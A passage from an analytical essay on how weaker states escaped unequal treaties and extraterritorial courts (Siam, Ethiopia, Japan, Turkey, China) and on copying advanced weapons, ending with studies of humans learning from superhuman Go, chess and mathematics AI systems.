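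He was largely right. Jens Westengard, Strobel's successor, discovered in 1909 that American missionaries were worried about losing land they had no clear title to. He arranged for Siam to offer them proper deeds, and their board in New York then told the State Department it was ready to accept Siamese jurisdiction. An official in Washington also offered talks on a new commercial treaty, which Westengard had not expected.

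Westengard urged the Siamese government, which employed him, to accept an American offer of tariff autonomy, pointing out that a 3 per cent duty would not pay for the reforms Siam needed. Prince Devawongse, the foreign minister, cared more about jurisdiction, and Siam turned the offer down. Siam probably lost less by refusing than it seems, because the other treaty powers could still have held it to 3 per cent.

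Francis Sayre, a Harvard law professor and President Wilson's son-in-law, is the best known of the advisers. He was leaving Siam in 1924 when the king asked him to negotiate in Europe. In January 1925, with the French treaty almost ready, news reached Paris that a man had assaulted a Frenchwoman in Siam. The French government hesitated to sign. Sayre persuaded it to go ahead while keeping the right to reopen negotiations if the man's trial revealed a problem with Siamese justice, and France signed on 14 February.

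Sayre then went to London, where he met the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, on 23 and 24 February. By 7 March Britain had agreed to negotiate. Sayre thought Siam would have had no hope of a good treaty without his conversations, because Foreign Office officials knew so little about the country. The speed of the decision supports him, but France had also signed its treaty three weeks earlier, which gave Britain a new reason to agree.

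Oblas warns against giving the advisers too much credit. Prince Charoon, the Siamese minister in Paris, had conducted the French negotiations alone from 1919 to 1923. Siamese diplomats had worked out the general approach to courts and tariffs before Sayre was involved. The advisers added access and skill at arguing in terms that Western officials accepted.

The advisers also seem to have been loyal to Siam. In 1916 the American minister in Bangkok complained that Westengard had done nothing for American interests and that Siam had appointed 177 British subjects while he was in office. But following their advice could still require sacrifices. Strobel, on his own initiative, proposed that Siam give up the Malay states, and many Siamese officials thought he was wrong.

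### The two versions of the Treaty of Wuchale

Ethiopia's conflict with Italy began with a treaty that had different meanings in its two languages. Italy already held territory on the Red Sea coast when it signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Menelik II in May 1889. Under the Amharic version of Article 17, Menelik could use the Italian government in his dealings with other powers, while under the Italian version he agreed to do so. Italy told other European governments that the article made Ethiopia a protectorate, a country whose foreign relations another state controls.

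Another article of the *Treaty of Wuchale* stated that the two versions agreed perfectly and that both were official, so there was no simple legal way to decide between them.

The difference between the Italian and Amharic texts may not have started as a plan to take over Ethiopia. The historian Carlo Giglio argues in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* that Rome only wanted Menelik to send his diplomatic messages through Italy, which would have given it more influence than its rivals. Menelik refused to be obliged to do this, and the Italian negotiator, Pietro Antonelli, agreed to make it optional. The Amharic text recorded the change. But Antonelli, who trusted spoken understandings more than written ones, left the wording he had brought from Rome in the Italian text. If Giglio is right, Italy based its claim on a clause that its own negotiator had agreed to change.

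Menelik rejected the claim and renounced the treaty in 1893. Diplomacy failed, and the two countries went to war.

### Rifles and the battle of Adwa

Menelik had been collecting European weapons for years. In 1887 Arthur Rimbaud, the French poet turned trader, brought him about 2,000 old rifles. Italy supplied thousands more while it hoped to make him an ally, and lent him money that he could spend on arms. French merchants sold him weapons through the Red Sea ports, and Russia gave him some help. These suppliers had reasons to arm Ethiopia even if they cared little about it. France did not want Italy to dominate the region, and the merchants wanted to make money.

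Rivalry helped Ethiopia obtain the means to fight, as it had helped Japan build a navy. But Japan was also learning to make much of what it needed, while Ethiopia remained dependent on imports.

At Adwa, in northern Ethiopia, General Oreste Baratieri commanded about 17,000 to 18,000 men, including several thousand Eritreans, and had 56 artillery pieces. Menelik had perhaps 100,000 men, though estimates vary by tens of thousands. Most of them had firearms, and he had about 40 artillery pieces. Both sides were short of food, and Menelik might soon have had to withdraw, but the Italian prime minister, Francesco Crispi, was pressing Baratieri to act.

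Baratieri advanced in separate columns during the night before 1 March 1896. His maps were poor, and one column went too far ahead. The Ethiopians attacked it with far greater numbers and then defeated the others before they could support each other. About 6,000 men died on the Italian side, and the Ethiopians captured around 3,000. Probably between 4,000 and 7,000 Ethiopians died.

Ethiopia was much weaker than Italy in industry and wealth. But it only had to defeat the army Italy had sent into the highlands, and it had several times as many men there. Crispi's government fell within days of the defeat. In the Treaty of Addis Ababa, signed on 26 October 1896, Italy cancelled the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia's independence without conditions. Italy kept its colony of Eritrea.

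### How far the victory reached

Other governments soon wanted agreements with Menelik. France signed a border convention with him in March 1897, and Britain signed a treaty two months later. *Treaties between Ethiopia, Britain and France, 1897* (Plaut, 2018) quotes the British treaty, in which Menelik promised to do all he could to stop weapons reaching the Mahdists, who were fighting Britain in Sudan. Britain now needed his help, which is good evidence that Adwa had changed how Britain saw Ethiopia.

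Ethiopia also kept legal control over foreigners for a decade. In August 1906 Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that no arrangements exempted any foreign power's subjects from local jurisdiction there (Hansard 1906). Siam had far less legal control over foreigners at the time.

But the European powers had not fully accepted Ethiopia as an equal. In December 1906 Britain, France and Italy made an agreement about its future without including it. The text, published by the UK Foreign Office (1907), said that their earlier treaties did not affect the emperor's sovereign rights. Feyissa's *European Extraterritoriality in Semicolonial Ethiopia* says the three powers had agreed that none of them would dominate Ethiopia alone. Their rivalry protected Ethiopia from any one of them, but it did not stop them from discussing how to divide their influence there.

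The Franco-Ethiopian treaty of January 1908 gave French consuls jurisdiction over cases between French citizens or people under French protection, until Ethiopia had a European-style legal system. The treaty also fixed taxes on French goods at 10 per cent. Many other countries had most-favoured-nation clauses, so almost every foreigner in Ethiopia gained similar rights.

Menelik agreed to give up some jurisdiction in the treaty at least partly to get a railway. French investors had begun a line from Djibouti, but work on the section to Addis Ababa had stopped during a dispute with the French government. Work resumed only after the treaty, and the line took almost another decade to reach the capital. Siam, by contrast, had borrowed money for a railway while recovering jurisdiction.

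These terms were still milder than the ones Siam had accepted in the 1850s. An Ethiopian judge heard cases between Ethiopians and French subjects in consultation with the consul, under the law of the defendant's country. If they could not agree, the emperor decided. Ethiopia did not set up a regular court for these cases until 1922. The court's judges were Ethiopians with no formal training in European law, and they often applied Ethiopian law anyway.

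Feyissa suggests three reasons for the mild terms. Few Europeans lived or invested in Ethiopia, so their governments had less to protect. The European powers also expected to turn African countries into colonies, which would make consular courts unnecessary. Menelik was confident after Adwa and suspicious of foreign demands. Feyissa thinks Menelik's attitude may have mattered most, but the small European presence, only about 5,000 people before the Italian occupation, could explain much of the result by itself.

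The protections could also spread to more people, as they had in Siam. In 1925 British officials invoked the French treaty to protect Somalis living in the borderlands, according to *Border Crimes, Extraterritorial Jurisdiction, and the Racialization of Sovereignty*. Ethiopia's rulers had not expected this. Haile Selassie, who came to power after Menelik, tried and failed to change the treaty.

Ethiopia also did not make the gains that Siam made by entering the First World War. *Ethiopia, International Law and the First World War* describes how its leaders were divided and the country stayed neutral. Joining the Allies might have earned Ethiopia some goodwill, but it could not have cancelled French rights as Siam cancelled Germany's, because France would have been an ally.

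### Italy's return

Italy invaded again in October 1935 with aircraft, poison gas and several hundred thousand men, and took Addis Ababa in May 1936. The victory at Adwa was evidence that Ethiopia could defeat the army Italy sent in 1896, but not that it could keep up as weapons improved.

The catch-up formula helps explain why. Buying rifles narrowed the military gap, but it did not make Ethiopia much better at producing or improving weapons, so the gap widened again once Italy had newer ones. Ethiopia also depended on foreign sellers, and in the months before the invasion Britain and France refused to license arms exports to either side. This hurt Ethiopia far more than Italy, which could make its own weapons.

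European states were still intense rivals in 1935, but their rivalry now worked against Ethiopia. In the 1890s a weaker state could benefit when Italy's rivals wanted to limit Italian power. By the 1930s Britain wanted Italy's cooperation more than it wanted to protect Ethiopia. According to sources that Feyissa cites, Britain later recognised Italian rule there because it hoped to keep Italy from joining Germany.

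The invasion also ended British consular jurisdiction, which had depended on the French treaty of 1908. According to a British government file in the Qatar Digital Library, British subjects no longer needed protection from Ethiopian law because Italian law had replaced it. Britain was prepared to give up its legal privileges under a European ruler, though it had kept them while Ethiopia was independent. Military strength alone cannot explain this, since Britain was far stronger than Italy in 1936. The case supports Kayaoglu's view that ideas about which countries were "civilised" also mattered.

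British troops helped drive the Italians out in 1941, and Haile Selassie returned from exile. He depended on Britain and had little choice but to sign an agreement in January 1942 that gave foreigners the right to have their cases heard in the High Court, with at least one British judge. A committee that included British lawyers would check new laws. In 1944 the two governments removed the requirement for a British judge, but people could still ask for a judge with experience in another country.

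Christine Sandford, a British writer, thought the 1942 agreement had freed Ethiopia from foreign legal privileges, because it did not bring back the old mixed court. Feyissa argues that the agreement strengthened those privileges, and that they lasted until Ethiopia reformed its laws in the 1960s. Who is right depends partly on what counts as extraterritoriality. The British judges sat in Ethiopian courts, but the European judges required by the 1909 treaty also sat in Siam's own courts. Feyissa's argument is stronger on who held power, because Menelik had been able to limit the consuls' role after Adwa, while Haile Selassie had to accept British judges after Britain had restored him to his throne.

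## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

Japan, China, Siam, Ethiopia and Turkey all had to give British consuls a say in legal cases involving British subjects, and all five eventually ended the practice. The table compares them on the four conditions. The ratings are rough judgements and do not come from a published scale. The dates are Kayaoglu's for British jurisdiction, except for Ethiopia, which he leaves out.

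| | Could it copy the lead? | State capacity | Rivalry among the strong | Victory in battle | How British jurisdiction ended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Strong after 1871 | Helped with ships and loans, less with treaties | Yes, but after Britain had signed | Negotiation | 43 (1856–1899) |
| Siam | Yes, but it copied little | Good in the centre, weak at the edges | Helped, but cost it land | No | Negotiation | 82 (1855–1937) |
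| Turkey | Yes | Partial | Little help before 1917 | Yes, in 1922 | Negotiation | 98 (1825–1923) |
| China | Yes | Weak | Little help before 1943 | No | Negotiation | 110 (1833–1943) |
| Ethiopia | It could buy rifles but not make them | Enough to raise an army | Helped in the 1890s, hurt in 1935 | Yes, in 1896 | Italian conquest | 28 (1908–1936) |

Japan had the most capable government and negotiated its way out of its treaties fastest. The other columns in the table are much weaker predictors, including victory in battle. Siam got out of its treaties without a victory, and Ethiopia's victory did not keep consular jurisdiction out of the country.

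Some of the starting dates are a little arbitrary. Kayaoglu counts China from 1833, when the British government took over the East India Company's judicial powers there, and Turkey from 1825, when it took over the Levant Company's.

Turkey's case suggests that legal reform alone was not enough to end foreign jurisdiction. The Treaty of Paris of 1856 admitted the Ottoman Empire to the public law of Europe, and over the following decades the empire adopted European-style codes and procedures, as Western governments had demanded. *The Ottoman Empire's Elusive Dream of Sovereignty* (Kayaoglu 2010) finds that those governments refused every request to give up their courts up to 1914. On 9 September of that year, the Ottomans announced that foreign jurisdiction would end on 1 October. Even Germany and Austria, soon to be their wartime allies, rejected this and accepted it only in 1917. The Allies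 held out until the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923, after Turkish nationalist armies had defeated Greece.

### Eleven places that came under colonial rule

These five countries are a misleading sample because most of them survived as independent states, unlike most places in their position. Kayaoglu lists sixteen places where Britain had extraterritorial jurisdiction. In eleven, that jurisdiction ended because an imperial power took the place over, six times by occupation and five times by declaring a protectorate. France took four of the eleven and Britain three. Once one power ruled a territory, the others gave up their courts there. Japan likewise took over Korea in 1910, a year before it regained control of its own tariff.

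Of the sixteen listed states under British jurisdiction, only Japan, Turkey, Iran, Siam and China negotiated an end to it. The other eleven were conquered or became protectorates. Adding Ethiopia, which was also conquered, would make that twelve of seventeen.

The dates are even more discouraging. Twelve of Kayaoglu's sixteen cases ended by 1914, and of those only Japan's ended by negotiation. Seven of the eleven places that came under colonial rule did so within 31 years of the start of British jurisdiction, while Japan, the fastest negotiator, needed 43 years. The four later cases all ended by negotiation.

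For most of these states, the hard part was staying independent long enough. By the 1920s, a state that had stayed independent could expect to get rid of its British courts eventually, even if, like Siam, it had not won a war as Turkey had. Ethiopia is the main exception. The pattern suggests that something changed for all of these states after the First World War, and that the four conditions may explain which states survived better than they explain which got their treaties revised.

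To test that, someone would have to rate Madagascar, Korea, Egypt and Morocco on the same conditions. If several of them had capable governments and could buy modern weapons, the case for those conditions would look much weaker. Many of the eleven were also small, and a country the size of Tonga could not have followed Japan's example however well it governed itself.

"Negotiation" covers very different experiences, too. Siam gave up four Malay states in its most important settlement, and Turkey had just won a war.

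### Power, civilisation or working courts

Strength explains some of what happened. Bertie wanted to negotiate with Japan in 1894 partly because Britain could not easily enforce the old treaty, and Turkey got what it wanted after a victory. But strength does not explain very well which countries had extraterritorial rights. Greek and British merchants competed directly in the Ottoman Empire, and both had their own courts there, though Britain had no obvious reason to help protect its competitors. The Ottomans never claimed such rights in the small Balkan states, though they had Muslim minorities to protect there. Kayaoglu thinks Japan was the only non-Western state that did claim them. China's treaty with Korea, which Suzuki considers unequal in effect, may be another exception.

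The political scientist Gerrit Gong offered a different explanation in 1984. He argued that European states applied a "standard of civilization" and treated a country as a full member of international society only once it met the standard. In his account, the country had to do five things:

1. protect basic rights, especially those of foreigners;
2. run an organised government that could defend itself;
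3. follow international law and provide justice to foreigners and its own people alike;
4. keep up regular diplomatic relations;
5. conform to European customs, which ruled out practices such as slavery and polygamy.

This explains why Western governments never imposed their courts on Latin American states, even weak ones. It also explains the Dutch prime minister's doubts about Japan in 1895.

A government could always say that a country had not yet met the standard. Lai's *Sovereignty and "Civilization"* describes the language of civilisation as vague and as a cover for power politics. Japan used this vagueness well in arguing for its admission, while China was slow to see how much the language mattered. The vagueness is also a problem for historians. If we decide that a country met the standard because the powers gave up their courts there, we can't also use the standard to explain why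 they gave them up. The Ottoman Empire is the clearest test, since Europe formally admitted it in 1856 but kept its courts there for another 67 years.

Gong's list also mixes several causes together. The second item is partly about military strength and the third is about courts.

*The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty* (Kayaoglu 2007) compares Japan with China and argues that the creation of a working, state-run legal system, rather than power or culture, explains when Western states gave up extraterritoriality. This explanation is more useful than Gong's standard because we can check it against dates.

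The dates fit Kayaoglu's theory in Japan and Siam, where British jurisdiction ended within about two years of the new codes taking full effect. But Turkey adopted its new civil code, based on Switzerland's, only in 1926, three years after Lausanne. The theory could still hold if the earlier Ottoman reforms had already created a modern legal system, but then it is hard to see why the powers waited so long.

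Concern about the quality of justice can't have been the whole reason for keeping consular courts, because many of them were not very good. According to the Japan Society's review of *The British Courts and Extra-territoriality in Japan, 1859-1899*, the British judges tried hard to be fair, though local assessors sometimes favoured British litigants. The other treaty powers insisted that Japanese justice was not good enough for their citizens, but they lacked the money and the will to run their own courts in Japan properly.

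Howland argues in *The Territorial Foundations of the Sovereign State in East Asia* that Japan and China could claim equal standing only after securing jurisdiction over their own land, and that they had to consolidate their territory so that foreign powers could not claim footholds nearby. This view makes Siam's transfer of the Malay states easier to understand.

Legal reform is probably the best explanation for why Britain chose to negotiate with Japan before China. It explains the timing less well, because the powers' final decision often depended on what else they wanted at the time.

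### When the powers broke ranks

Kayaoglu describes a united front among the powers at Tokyo in 1882, and he finds the same at later conferences in Washington in 1921 and Lausanne in 1923. This counts against the idea that rivalry among the powers supplied the remaining pressure if legal reform was not enough. If the powers had been using these rights against one another, we would expect at least one to have publicly broken ranks to win Japan's favour.

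Rivalry between governments is hard to see at a conference, because they go there to agree on a common position and any government that wants a private deal has good reason to keep quiet about it. Japan got its treaties revised in separate talks, in which each government wanted something different. France and Germany wanted warship orders. The United States objected to giving Japanese people the same rights to enter and settle that Americans would get in Japan. According to American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality Japan*, it signed in November 1894 after Japan agreed to exempt laws on labourers and their immigration. None of these governments had to give up its courts until 1899, so Japan was bargaining for commitments that would take effect several years later.

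War divided the powers far more than trade did. In 1914 Germany and Austria refused to accept the end of their rights in the Ottoman Empire, but by 1917 the Ottomans had been fighting on their side for more than two years. That same year, Siam joined the war against Germany and Austria and cancelled their rights in Siam.

Britain and the United States gave up extraterritoriality in China in 1943 in a similar way. Kayaoglu (2010), in *China's Struggle for Sovereignty*, notes that they took the initiative when China was not pressing them very hard. The historian Nicholas Clifford sees their decision as a gesture of support for a wartime ally. Akira Iriye thinks they wanted to answer Japanese propaganda about Anglo-American imperialism. Other historians point out that the war had already ended extraterritoriality in practice, so the two governments gave up little. All of these explanations depend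 on a war between the treaty powers. Chinese nationalists had campaigned against the foreign courts for decades, sometimes violently, without getting rid of them.

The rivalry condition should therefore be narrower: rivalry among strong states helps a weaker state only if at least one of them wants something the weaker state can provide, such as an alliance or a large order for ships, more than it wants to keep its privileges. Ethiopia found in 1935 that strong states can be bitter rivals without helping a weaker one. Rivals can also settle their differences at the weaker side's expense. Kayaoglu lists Germany and the United States as the occupiers who ended British jurisdiction in Samoa.

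A united front was not always enough to save the courts, either. The powers stuck together at Lausanne and lost them anyway.

### Selling the means to catch up

The four conditions leave out the important help Japan got from the treaty powers, which sold it ships and machinery, lent it money and let it hire their engineers. They could have refused, or attacked before Japan was ready. This suggests a fifth condition, that the stronger powers tolerate the weaker state's rise and sell it what it needs to catch up. The condition fails if they withhold weapons, machinery, teachers or credit, or if they attack first.

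Like Japan, Germany benefited from foreign technology. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) notes that Germany bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876. By 1906 the two countries were in a naval arms race, but a British company still agreed to set up a turbine plant in Germany. The German navy also bought a British rangefinder, which experts thought was the best available, to test its own design against it.

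By the 1920s Japan, which had fought Russia with mostly British-built ships, could build warships as good as anyone's in its own dockyards.

Being able to buy modern weapons was clearly not enough, because China bought from the same shipyards as Japan and lost. It was probably close to necessary for a country that could not yet make them, as Ethiopia found when Britain and France refused to license arms exports in 1935.

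Rivalry between governments may explain some of this tolerance, but not all of it. If Britain had refused to build Japan's battleships, French shipyards would have taken the work. But rivalry does not explain why a British firm sold rangefinders to Britain's main naval rival. The firm presumably wanted the money, and the British government did not prevent the sale. In a market with many private sellers, a weaker state does not need a friendly government as long as governments do not interfere.

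The powers also had little reason to fear Japan at first. If they were tolerant because they underestimated Japan, the fourth and fifth conditions conflict, because a victory that impresses stronger states also gives them a reason to stop selling to the winner. Russia, Germany and France intervened after Japan beat China, but they did not cut off Japan's supply of warships, and two of the three later sold it more. Britain also kept selling, because it was more worried about Russia.

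### Whether copying became harder

Even a state that can buy a weapon may be unable to use it well. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that adopting a new way of fighting requires both money and an organisation that can change enough to use it. He examines aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism. If an innovation is too expensive, states look for alternatives such as alliances. If it requires a major reorganisation of recruitment, training and tactics, fewer states will adopt it, even if they can afford to.

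The Chinese defeat at the Yalu fits this well, because China had bought the heaviest battleships in the region without building an organisation that could supply them and train their crews.

Organisational capacity is hard to measure, however. Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age to judge how flexible it is, on the theory that older groups become more rigid. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli reply that a group's size would be a better guide. Without an agreed measure, it is too easy to blame any navy's defeat on its organisation.

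In their own article, the Gillis examine whether rising states can still copy advanced weapons cheaply and quickly. They argue that the copier must already have, or easily acquire, the laboratories, factories and skilled workers needed to use foreign designs, and that the knowledge behind the weapon must be able to spread. They think both conditions were fairly easy to meet around 1900 but have become much harder to meet because weapons are so much more complex.

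A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Components can interfere with each other, so problems can multiply faster than parts. Since n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, 500 components form about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 form about 45 billion. These counts greatly exaggerate the work involved, because most pairs never affect each other. Software adds more problems. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

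More of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down, so Japan's translators could not have done much with it. The United States struggled to make more Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s and almost all of the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

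States that rely on spies have the same difficulty. The Soviet Union learned from the Walker spy ring how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy a leading weapon. When Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships. Admiral Tirpitz had discouraged work on turbines and ignored intelligence about the new design, because larger ships would cost more and might lose him political support. Germany nevertheless matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. Six inches of German armour gave about as much protection as 8 inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 per cent of British ones.

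China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. It had the wreck of an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999, and its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for stealth fighters. It spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. The J-20 still entered service in 2017 with engines that were too weak, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the American F-22. They estimate that copying saved China 14 to 20 per cent of the cost of each aircraft. At the prices they quote, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, the saving would be 16 to 30 per cent, which is still modest for an inferior aircraft.

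Japan also struggled, even though in the 1980s and 1990s it was rich, led the world in many areas of high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on, and cost at least twice as much.

The comparison with Germany makes copying in the past look easier than it usually was. In 1906 Germany was already a leading industrial power, with strong steel and chemical industries to draw on. Japan is a fairer comparison for a country starting well behind. Japan took roughly seventy years after Perry's arrival to build warships as good as any navy's. By that standard, China's twenty years on stealth fighters don't look especially slow.

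Robert Farley raises another objection in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). Governments now use export controls, patents and non-proliferation treaties to stop technology spreading. He argues that non-proliferation treaties exist because technical barriers alone are not high enough. He also thinks Gilli and Gilli say too little about the arms trade. If he is right, part of China's delay came from what other countries refused to sell it.

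In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis reply that China's industry was behind in engines and software as well as stealth. They point out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

Both sides may be partly right. If complex weapons depend more on experienced people and specialised machine tools, a stolen blueprint is less useful and export controls on those tools matter more. Japan could hire hundreds of foreign engineers and order a battleship from the yard that built Britain's own, whereas China could not order an F-22. So the fifth condition matters more as technology becomes more complex, and the Gillis' two cases cannot show how much of the difference was due to complexity alone.

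Gilli and Gilli's evidence stops in early 2019, when the J-20 had been in service for little more than a year. It shows that copying was slow and expensive, not that it failed, and they do not claim that China was bound to fail. China also did not need to match every American weapon to become a serious rival. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) treats China's rise as having already transformed the balance of power.

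## What humans have learned from machines that outplay them

Go and chess are the best tests of whether people can close an AI system's lead by copying it, because programs have been far better than people at both games for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Professionals have studied such programs closely ever since, and there are good records of how people played before and after.

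### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players improved little between 1950 and 2016, then got noticeably better within a few years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured this using KataGo, another program that plays far above human level. They took 5.8 million moves from professional games, looking only at the first sixty moves of each. In every position KataGo chose its own best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the player made. The score for a move is

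decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A move that matches KataGo's scores 100. A move that leaves the player with a 49 per cent chance of winning, when KataGo's would have left 52 per cent, scores 97.

After superhuman Go programs arrived, a typical professional move scored about 0.6 percentage points higher in win probability, as estimated by the program KataGo. Each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, the gains would add up to about 18 points, raising the chance of winning an even game from 50% to 68%. The true benefit was probably smaller, because KataGo's estimates assume near-perfect play afterwards and people often lose an advantage.

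Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it produces a sequence that no earlier game in their records contains. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards they scored only 0.09 points lower, and players left known sequences earlier in the game.

Memorising the programs' moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but it can't explain all of it. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they counted only moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 per cent of the total. They also found it in moves 21 to 50, after 99 per cent of games have left all known sequences. Players even responded better just after an opponent had made a move KataGo would not have chosen.

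The study compares two periods and has no group of professionals who never saw the programs, so something else could have helped players improve. But scores had barely changed in the previous 66 years, so a coincidence seems unlikely. A more serious problem is that KataGo, which scored the moves, is closely related to the programs the players learned from, so players may have scored higher partly for adopting a program's style. Still, KataGo judges moves much better than any person does, so a move it rates higher is usually better.

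An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that players benefited from seeing the programs' reasoning. Similarly, people in Japan learned little from the locomotive the Americans demonstrated in 1854 until they had books that explained how such machines worked.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves the ideas behind the programs' moves. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to extract some of a program's knowledge and teach it to people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

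When AlphaZero looks at a position, its network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction v in the space of those lists. They looked for a v that gave a higher score to positions along the line of play AlphaZero chose than to positions along a worse line it had considered:

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(worse)

They picked the simplest direction that satisfied this at every step, meaning the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values. They then kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both tests.

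Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve a set of chess puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what those concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

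Overall, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If it describes the variation between concepts, it should be at least 0.32, given the counts above. The gain would still probably not be due to chance, but the evidence would be weaker than the published error suggests.

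The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson. Schut and colleagues accept that the first set may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely for such experienced players. They call the result a proof of concept.

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

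Grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so they only had to learn a new way of combining these ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts appear in AlphaZero's network as it trains. This overlap probably made the lessons possible. It may be much smaller in a field where an AI system uses ideas that nobody has named.

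The grandmasters did not always use an idea they knew. In an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then played a different one.

### Whether the gap narrowed

People got better, but the programs stayed far ahead. In late 2025 Magnus Carlsen led the official chess ratings with about 2840. Lists compiled from games between programs put the best, Stockfish, at around 3650. In the Elo system that both use, a player who is D points behind should expect to score this share of the available points:

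share = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With a gap of 810 points, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games, the equivalent of two draws. This estimate is approximate because programs and people rarely play each other and their ratings come from separate pools.

Chess ratings measure players against each other, so if all the leading grandmasters learn equally from the same programs, their ratings stay the same. The best human players may therefore have kept improving even though Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882 in 2014.

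The evidence from Go is clearer. A 68 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 130 Elo points, so 130 points is a generous estimate of what professionals gained in the opening. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, and DeepMind rated it more than 1,400 points higher. People learned a good deal from the 2016 program, but its successor was much further ahead of them.

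Studying AI raised b, the follower's growth rate in the catch-up formula, from almost nothing, but not above a, the leader's growth rate. Human learning also depends on a brain that, without biological or electronic enhancement, stays much the same from one generation to the next, while developers can build a larger network whenever they can pay for it.

### Proofs that few people can read

Learning from a machine is unusually easy in Go and chess, because a player can ask a program about any position, get an answer in seconds and quickly find out whether the advice works. In research, it is much harder to get answers and test them this quickly.

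Mathematics became a test case on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by a model it had not released. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate answers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

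OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

Later checking seems to have been slow. On 29 November, the number of withdrawn papers was still three, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest may be mostly right, or few people may have read them closely. About 42 per cent of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly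 serious ones.

A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Others were more positive. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he saw cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard called their publication the start of a new era.

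This is a little like the position of Ishikawa Masatatsu, who needed a year and a translator to discover that his English book was about cotton spinning, although Ishikawa had the advantage of a book written to teach people. Mathematicians can use a theorem without following its proof, much as Japan could sail a battleship before it could build one. But they will have learned the model's methods only when they use them in their own proofs, and eight weeks was too short to show whether they would.

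The difference in speed is harder to overcome. Experts normally take months or years to check a major result, and the model produced hundreds in one release. Even if every paper were clear, mathematicians could learn more than ever before and still fall further behind.

### Learning from AI and losing skill to it

So far, the people who have learned from machines have been experts trying to understand them. Most people use AI to get something done, which can leave them less skilled.

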